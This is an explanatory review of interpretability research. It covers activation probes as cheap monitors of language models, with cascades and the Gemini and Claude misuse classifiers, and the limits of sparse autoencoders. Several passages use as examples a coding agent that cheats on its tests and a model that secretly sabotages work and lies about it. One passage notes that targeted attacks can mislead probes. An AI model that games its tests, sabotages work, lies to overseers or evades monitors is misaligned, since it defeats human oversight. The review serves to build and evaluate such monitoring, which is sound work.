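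A probe that does worse than the baseline can still be useful if the two together do better than the baseline alone. Suppose a fine-tuned classifier catches 80 of 100 bad actions and a probe catches only 60. If 12 of the probe's 60 are ones the classifier missed, the two together catch 92. The researcher still has to check that the pair doesn't raise more false alarms, since any classifier can catch more bad actions by flagging more actions overall.

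The rule is about accuracy and doesn't mention cost, although low cost has since become the main practical argument for probes.

### From labelled examples to a threshold

The simplest probe for a whole text averages a score over its *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns the average into a probability:

*p* = σ((1/*n*) Σ *w* · *xⱼ* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *xⱼ* is the activation at token *j*, *w* is a list of weights the same length as *xⱼ*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

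To catch a coding agent that cheats on its tests, a researcher can train this probe the same way as the one for French, labelling honest code 0 and cheating code 1. She takes activations from a middle layer and fits *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* for a cheating example and −ln(1 − *p*) for an honest one. If the averaged score plus *b* is 2, then *p* is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the code really cheats and 2.13 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

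Next she chooses the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, using validation examples kept out of training. The choice depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed detections. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

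Suppose one threshold gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary requests and misses 5% of attacks, while a stricter one gives false alarms on 0.2% and misses 12% (these numbers are invented). If false alarms have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, the first threshold scores (0.5 + 0.25)/55 = 1.36% and the second (0.1 + 0.6)/55 = 1.27%. The researcher would pick the second because its score is lower, even though it misses more than twice as many attacks.

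She then tests the probe on data from a different distribution. For example, if she trained it on exercises written in-house, she might test it on customers' projects, because testing it on more of those exercises would only show that it had learned them.

Finally, she compares how much computation each method needs. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

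### When one action in ten thousand is bad

A probe can look excellent in such a test and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is rare. If 100 out of a million actions are bad, a probe that catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only 0.94% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

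A second, stronger classifier can check the cases that the probe flags. In the table, whose figures are all illustrative, it catches 98% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Bad actions caught | False alarms | Real alarms as a share of all alarms | Actions the stronger classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0 |
| Stronger classifier on everything | 98 | 1,000 | 8.9% | 1,000,000 |
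| Both in sequence, unrelated errors | 93 | 10 | 90% | 10,094 |
| Both in sequence, related errors | 93 | 500 | 16% | 10,094 |

This sequence, called a cascade, uses about 1% as much compute as running the stronger classifier on everything, and far more of its alarms are real. But the 90% share of real alarms assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Harmless actions that fool a probe are probably harder than average for any classifier. If the stronger classifier wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 0.1%, as in the last row, the share of real alarms drops to 16%. A cascade therefore works best when its two stages make different kinds of mistakes.

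The second stage cannot catch anything the probe missed, so in practice a developer would lower the probe's threshold and accept more false alarms at the first stage, along with the extra work of checking them.

### What Open Philanthropy preferred

This is why Open Philanthropy preferred probes with high recall (they still catch most bad actions) on data unlike their training data. Further checks can remove false alarms, but an action the probe misses goes through. Open Philanthropy also suggested searching for cases that a probe wrongly passes and adding them to its training set.

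Open Philanthropy also preferred probes that judge the model's outputs rather than its inputs. A probe that recognises a false statement in a user's message shows that the model represents something about truth, but a monitor needs to detect when the model is about to state a falsehood itself. Similarly, a dangerous request does no harm if the model refuses it, and a model may do something harmful that nobody asked for.

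Open Philanthropy was especially interested in detecting falsehoods, because an accurate lie detector would expose many other kinds of bad action. A model that sabotages a project, for instance, would probably have to lie when someone asked what it had done.

Open Philanthropy's other preference was for probes trained off-policy, on examples that the monitored model didn't write. Developers may have few or no real cases of their model sabotaging its work, but they can write examples, or have another model write them, and record the monitored model's activations as it processes the text. However, if all the bad examples come from another model and all the good ones from the monitored model, a probe can separate them perfectly by style and may not learn to detect sabotage. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking good and bad examples from the same source, but they still need to test the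 probe on behaviour that the monitored model produces itself.

### Probes against language models

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with both alternatives in the call's rule, prompted and fine-tuned language models. The task was to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as those in which a user asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records and attempts to get harmful answers.

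On average, the probes ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They performed comparably to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

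They then sent the cases the probe was least certain about to a language model and averaged the two scores. This often beat either method alone, even when the language model did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The combination came close to the best baseline, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, at a much lower cost, but didn't beat it. The probes therefore satisfied the combination clause against weaker baselines but not against the strongest.

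Training the probes on as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved them, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the language models on those examples. Under the call's rule, the language models should have had the same labels, so this result doesn't show which method is better. The fine-tuned models in the main comparison were also much smaller than the monitored model.

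A conversation can be high-stakes without the model doing anything wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on linear probes for strategic deception came closer to the lie detector that Open Philanthropy wanted. McKenzie and colleagues cite it as showing that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found in 2024 that an earlier set of truth probes failed simple tests of generalisation. Good results on several datasets are encouraging but don't guarantee that a probe will recognise a new kind of lie.

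### Sparse autoencoders as a basis for probes

The call also suggested training probes on the units of a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. If an autoencoder's units correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might avoid relying on those patterns and generalise better.

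In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder units whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a probe to those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

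With so many methods and tasks, autoencoder probes would do best on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each task on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured it on unseen test data. They did this both with and without autoencoder probes as an option. With ample, balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when those probes were excluded.

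The researchers expected autoencoder probes to help more under difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. Adding these probes as an option still gave no average improvement. Autoencoder probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

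In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. The test also included harmless requests that mention harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a passage in capitals.

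Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single autoencoder unit couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 units could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These did worse too, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information about harmful intent.

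After these and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent, but they used different tasks and reached the same conclusion. Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed this difference before testing, which would also have kept ordinary probes from exploiting it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can detect such flaws too.

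### Probes in production

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published reports on probes for real products. Kramár and colleagues developed their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They compared many probe designs with prompted Gemini models. The table gives error rates for three probes and one prompted model.

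| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, very long harmless requests | Missed attacks, short requests | Missed attacks, very long requests | Missed attacks, conversations of several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
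| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The simple average failed on very long requests because thousands of ordinary tokens outweighed the few that mattered. Taking the highest moving average solved this but raised the false alarm rate on long harmless requests to almost 14%. The selected probe scores each window of ten tokens, giving more weight to more relevant tokens, and takes the highest score. This kept both kinds of error low, even though Kramár and colleagues trained the probe only on shorter texts. Training an older design directly on long texts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

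In Kramár and colleagues' main results, prompted Flash has the lowest overall error, at 2.04%. One of their new probes has an error of 2.50%, though they write that it outperforms every language model. The advantage of combining a probe with Flash is clearer. When the selected probe passed Flash only the 8% of requests it classified with the least confidence, the pair had a lower error than either alone, but the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this kind of cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

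There were enough labelled examples to train the probes, so Open Philanthropy's rule would arguably have called for a fine-tuned classifier as well, but the language-model baselines were only prompted. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the baselines, so poor wording is unlikely to explain the result.

Anthropic's system protects Claude against users who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. For the 2026 system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get such help. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public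 collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attempts, fewer than a small fine-tuned classifier and nearly as few as a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe's scores also differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores differed from each other. Open Philanthropy's rule allowed for this kind of gain from combining classifiers, which is also a reason to expect a cascade to work. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average using the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

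In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a Haiku classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system flags it for refusal. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about an eighth as much computation as an earlier cascade without a probe. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

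The summary also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87% from the original system's 0.38%. But the earlier cascade without a probe refused only 0.036% of traffic, so adding the probe reduced computation without reducing refusals further. It is also unclear from the new system's 0.05% refusal rate how many of the refused queries were real attacks. If 1 query in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught all of them, four in five of its refusals would be mistakes.

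Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the new system is safer, though it does suggest that the large saving did not come with an obvious loss of protection.

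### Labels and unfamiliar data

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the labels, including the labeller's mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test conversations, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's judgments of what counts as high-stakes. People who checked a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, sometimes more than they agreed with one another. But the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so their test conversations were easier to classify than real traffic. Their probe also relied on certain words. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

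Labels for whole conversations create another difficulty when a monitor has to judge text as it appears. Two conversations may begin identically and only one turn harmful. An ordinary training loss pushes the probe to predict a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens to get *zₜ*, then weight the loss at each position by

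exp(*zₜ*) / Σ exp(*zₛ*)

where the sum covers all positions in the conversation. With only two positions, scoring −4 and 3, the weights would be about 0.1% and 99.9%. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation later deserves an alarm. In their tests, averaging and weighting together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

Errors in test labels make results harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled examples explain some of the poor scores in their study. Even experts may disagree about which cybersecurity requests are harmful, because harmful ones closely resemble legitimate defensive work.

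Generalisation is still the larger problem. No design in the Gemini study was best on every test set. The version of each probe that did best on validation data was often much worse on test data than the best available version, so the developers couldn't reliably tell which probes were good. Open Philanthropy had suggested collecting many datasets for the same bad action, training on a few and testing on the rest, which would at least show how much performance varies.

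Deliberate attacks make activation monitoring harder. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its outputs, but McKenzie and colleagues cite research showing that targeted attacks can mislead linear probes. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. All three treat the probe as one safeguard among several.

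### Whether this is realistic oversight

The production reports largely address Open Philanthropy's complaint for misuse. Two major developers have built probes for products with real users, and both found in their own tests that combining a probe with a language model gives better results for less money. Neither company reports how its probe compares with the monitored model fine-tuned as a classifier, which is the comparison Open Philanthropy had in mind. Anthropic had such a classifier, built from Sonnet 4, but used it to label the probe's training data and compared the probe with smaller classifiers. The savings may matter more than the missing comparison to a company deciding what to deploy.

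The complaint still applies to bad actions that the model chooses itself. The Gemini study covers only inputs. Anthropic's system also monitors outputs, but it looks for dangerous information that a user has asked for, and red-teamers can produce thousands of examples of that. Developers have far fewer genuine examples of a model secretly sabotaging its work or lying about its aims, and they may not know which of its ordinary outputs are examples. They would have to test a probe for such behaviour on staged examples, without knowing how closely these resemble real ones.

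## Finding feature representations: naming and fixing a limit of sparse autoencoders

By the time of the 2025 call, sparse autoencoders were the standard tool for finding features without labels. Open Philanthropy considered them "a significant breakthrough" but listed several problems it thought were fundamental. The area's one eligibility criterion therefore required applicants to say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, they wanted to tackle. For example, a method for recovering circular features that autoencoders break into pieces would have met the condition, while a 2% improvement in reconstructing activations would not have been enough.

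### What an autoencoder minimises

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a strength for every unit, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths. In the baseline design described in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they work as follows:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · (*a* − *b*) + *cᵢ*)

*â* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *a* is the activation, *dᵢ* is the direction that unit *i* writes, *eᵢ* is the direction it reads, and *b* and *cᵢ* are constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a unit is either off or has a positive strength. Training minimises the same reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty as before, ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*. Researchers usually keep each *dᵢ* at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty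 and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token.

Most of the problems on the list come directly from these formulas. The first is complicated feature geometry. The decoder adds up separate units, and no term in the loss concerns how their directions relate. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week around a circle, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51°. Two units at right angles could rebuild Tuesday with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, which add 1.40 to the penalty sum. A single unit pointing straight at Tuesday would add only 1. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a separate unit for each day, and a researcher who reads the units one at a time won't notice the circle. Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the call, argued in 2024 that researchers were neglecting this kind of structure among SAE units.

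The penalty can also make autoencoders miss the most basic variables. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes as perpendicular directions, and a text mentions a red triangle. A unit for "red" and a unit for "triangle", each at strength 1, add 2 to the sum. A single unit for "red triangle", pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation at strength 1.41, so it adds only 1.41. Twenty units would cover ten colours and ten shapes, but a dictionary with a hundred spare units can lower its loss by using one for each combination.

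Feature splitting has a similar cause. A small dictionary may have one unit for "dog", while a larger one has separate units for breeds or for the contexts where dogs come up. Bussmann and colleagues found in 2024 that larger autoencoders learn both features that smaller ones lack and finer versions of features the smaller ones have, so it is hard to tell when a dictionary is complete or which size has the right features.

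The two remaining problems are uncertain monosemanticity (a unit may not stand for a single concept) and reconstruction error that persists as dictionaries grow. The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers have to judge the units after training. The decoder can only add up a few fixed directions, so whatever the model stores in another form ends up in the reconstruction error, *a* − *â*.

### Scores that random networks can match

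An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of units, too many for people to interpret by hand. In a common automated method, a language model reads texts on which a unit is active and writes an explanation of the unit. Using only that explanation, it then predicts whether the unit is active on marked words in other passages. If its predictions are accurate, the unit gets a high score and looks interpretable.

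Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on anything the model has learned. They trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of research models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

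The control scored close to chance. But on the largest model, the scores for random and trained weights overlapped, and the usual reconstruction measures were often similar too. For the smallest models, copies with random weights scored noticeably lower than the originals, consistent with earlier results on one-layer networks.

A random network turns a given word into similar activations each time, even though it has learned nothing. Since most words are rare, an autoencoder can devote a unit to one of them, and the explanation "active on this word" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each unit responded to. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

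The trained autoencoders had therefore captured something extra that the scores didn't reflect, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim otherwise. But their result means that a clear explanation of a unit is weak evidence that training created the feature. They recommend routinely using randomised models as a baseline.

### The error that does not shrink

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2024 that widening an autoencoder reduces its error, but only down to a limit above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict the error vector *a* − *â* from the activation *a* with a linear formula, which explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Predicting the error this way should have been difficult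 if the autoencoders had missed only scattered rare features, so the result suggests that they mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space.

They called the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active units stayed the same. If that pattern holds, a larger dictionary would never remove the nonlinear error. With invented numbers, a small autoencoder might leave 25% of the variance unexplained, with 12 points from linear error and 13 from nonlinear error. A much larger one might leave 18% unexplained, with 5 points from linear error and still 13 from nonlinear error.

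Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear error to see whether the two differed. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its units were about five points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions, each roughly in proportion to its size.

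The autoencoder's output explained half of the variance in the nonlinear error, partly because the error is defined using that output. Some of the error may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than from nonlinear features stored in the model. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

### Nonlinear representations

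The first of Open Philanthropy's three project routes is to question the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims within it, linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that the next layer can recover a feature's value by multiplying the activation by a suitable direction, which need not be the one that stores the feature. An SAE likewise uses one direction, *dᵢ*, to represent a feature and another, *eᵢ*, to read its value. A successful linear probe is evidence for accessibility, but it doesn't show how the rest of the activation is organised.

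In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis differently, into the claim that every feature lies along a line and the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They challenged the first claim by looking for features that need at least two dimensions.

Any two features together take up two dimensions, so the researchers needed a definition that excludes mere pairs. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that are never active together. A circle of weekdays can't be split in either way, because knowing the horizontal position narrows down the vertical one, and both are needed to represent most days.

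Real data rarely fit such a definition exactly, so the researchers used two indices to measure how closely a feature fits it. The first is the smallest amount of information that one axis gives about the other, over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band across the cloud. An irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE units with similar directions and looked at the part of each activation that one group rebuilds. In GPT-2, they found days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The groups for these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

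A circle in a plot may play no part in the model's computation, so Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles.

Experiments on the two larger models showed that they use the circle to calculate. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month, then moved the point to the position of another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that the model could not use a copy of the original day stored there. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in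 Mistral, the angle determined which day the model favoured.

This is strong evidence against the claim that every feature is a line, but weaker evidence against autoencoders, because the autoencoder had found the pieces of the circle and grouping them recovered it. After debate among researchers, Engels and colleagues accepted that their circles are linear in a broader sense, since each lies within a small flat subspace. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether more exist.

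To show that an autoencoder missed a nonlinear feature, a researcher would first have to show that the model uses the feature, by changing its value inside the model and checking that the answers change as predicted. She would then run the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. If the model lost the ability that depends on the feature but kept others, and no group of the autoencoder's units encoded the feature, the autoencoder would have missed it.

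A researcher who claims to have found a nonlinear representation would also have to rule out a simpler, linear description. In 2022, Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the board state from a small transformer trained on the game Othello. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they labelled each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. The model had learned a linear representation of a different variable. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for cases where it would be hard to argue that the model had learned alternative features. In 2025 it considered the evidence for nonlinear representations weak in language models and strong in other architectures, such as the recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues.

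### When the probe invents the feature

A more powerful probe finds more kinds of representation, but it also finds more features that aren't in the model, an error Open Philanthropy calls probe hallucination. It prefers to check whether the supposed feature generalises to new data, whether changing it steers the model as expected, and whether the probe is selective.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task that has random labels. To make a control task for "this word names a living thing", a researcher tosses a coin once for each word in her vocabulary and keeps that label wherever the word appears. She trains the probe on some sentences and tests it on others. Because the labels have no pattern, the probe can only do well by recognising each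 word and memorising its label. If she tossed a new coin for every occurrence, no probe could beat chance on the test sentences, and the comparison would be useless.

Open Philanthropy added a second comparison, which uses real labels but activations from a suitably randomised model. The accuracies in this table are invented, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Probe | Real labels, trained model | Random labels, trained model | Real labels, randomised model | Selectivity | Gain over randomised model |
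|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 70% | 74% | 90 − 70 = 20 points | 90 − 74 = 16 points |
| Nonlinear | 96% | 91% | 92% | 96 − 91 = 5 points | 96 − 92 = 4 points |

The nonlinear probe is more accurate but gives weaker evidence that the model represents living things. It can memorise almost any division of the vocabulary, so its 96% accuracy may come mostly from memorising. It also does nearly as well on a model that has learned nothing, because random weights still preserve the identity of words, as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues. The researcher should next test both probes on words missing from the training set, where memorised labels for other words won't help much.

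High selectivity also does not prove that the model computes the property being probed. In the earlier example of the two digits, a small nonlinear probe might easily learn whether their sum is even but be unable to memorise a random label for every pair. The probe would then be highly selective even though the model never computes the sum. A comparison with the randomised model can reveal this if that model's activations preserve both digits, because the probe will succeed there too.

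Steering tests whether the model uses the variable, and the weekday circle passed such a test. A failed test is harder to interpret because a direction that detects a feature well may be nearly useless for steering, as the AxBench results showed.

### Features that are rarely off

The second route is to question the sparsity assumption. A feature that is active at strength 1 on one token in a hundred adds 0.01 to the average penalty sum, while one that is active at that strength on every token adds 1. In a TopK autoencoder, the always-active feature permanently uses one of the *k* places. The constant *b* can absorb such a feature only if its strength never changes.

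A token's position in the text is the best-known example. Every token has one, and the model needs it to keep track of word order. An autoencoder can represent position with a unit that is always on and incur the sparsity penalty, leave it in the reconstruction error, or split it across several units for ranges such as "near the start" and "around the hundredth word". The last option produces what Open Philanthropy calls microfeatures, highly specific units that represent what may be one general variable in the model.

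Open Philanthropy suggested studying how autoencoders handle position and using the results to look for other features that are not sparse. It also suggested merging microfeatures automatically. For example, an autoencoder may have many units for particular repeated words, while the model has one mechanism for all of them, an induction head. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs", it predicts "Dalloway".

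Adding a few ordinary directions with no sparsity penalty could provide evidence that an autoencoder had missed such a feature. For example, a model might predict badly from the reconstruction until three such directions are added and restore its use of word order. If changing the values along those directions then makes the model treat a late token as an early one, the missing information was a variable that the model uses. The linear error measured by Engels, Smith and Tegmark is a good place to look, since it seems to lie in whole subspaces that autoencoders don't learn. They suggest that adding the same kind of non-sparse directions might improve SAEs, but they did not test this.

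### Decomposing the weights

Both routes start from activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq, whom Open Philanthropy cites, argue that it may be impossible to find a model's true features by studying one activation space at a time. The third route is to split up the weights, which do the computing.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the approach developed. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, each component can involve weights throughout the network, so storing one component takes as much memory as storing the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, uses smaller pieces. Such methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms spread over several layers. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from April 2026, was the first to be applied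 to a full language model.

VPD splits each weight matrix *W* into a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

*W* ≈ Σ *uᵢvᵢᵀ*

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along *vᵢ* and writes that amount of *uᵢ*. For every token, a second network estimates the importance *gᵢ* of each piece, from 0 to 1. The method then tests these estimates by weakening the pieces:

*W*′ = Σ *mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ*, where *gᵢ* ≤ *mᵢ* ≤ 1

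A piece with an importance of 1 must have a multiplier *mᵢ* of 1, which leaves it intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any multiplier from 0 to 1. Training rewards low importances, as long as the model's output barely changes for any permitted choice of multipliers. Another term in the training loss discourages pieces from being important on too many tokens.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can miss pieces that matter, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one piece raises the score of the word "cat" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both belong in an account of what the model does. The stochastic method looks for such cases with random multipliers. VPD also searches for the multipliers that damage the model's output most.

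Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and on average 205 of them mattered for a given token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces switched on and the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to predict text equally well.

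| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the important pieces alone predict text only as well as the model did after 12% of its training. The corresponding figure was about 10% when an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million units replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

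They also compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. VPD gave better predictions for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective. With matched objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it did better when the test differed from the training objective. VPD's pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder units and showed less feature splitting.

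The search for damaging multipliers found a serious weakness. The altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be undesirable, but a difference this large means that many supposedly unimportant pieces still matter in some combination. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along *vᵢ* or against it, so monosemanticity is uncertain in weight decomposition too.

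For this route, a convincing case against SAEs would be a piece of the weights that the model needs for some behaviour, where no SAE unit corresponds to what the piece reads or writes. VPD's results on attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer, offer candidates. It found pieces that span several attention heads, including a pair that together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Researchers have struggled to apply the same activation-based method to both attention and the other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and they describe the results as predictable. They call this a proof of concept, and the model is tiny by current standards.

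### Different methods or better autoencoders

Open Philanthropy preferred substantially new methods over small changes that raise an established score. Many researchers were already working on new activation functions and losses for SAEs, and it wanted to avoid concentrating on a small part of the field. It still accepted thoughtful modifications, and it asked for a comparison on SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders, where those tests suited the new method. The results of Heap and colleagues support this preference, because raising a score by two points may mean very little if the score is nearly the same for a trained network and a random one.

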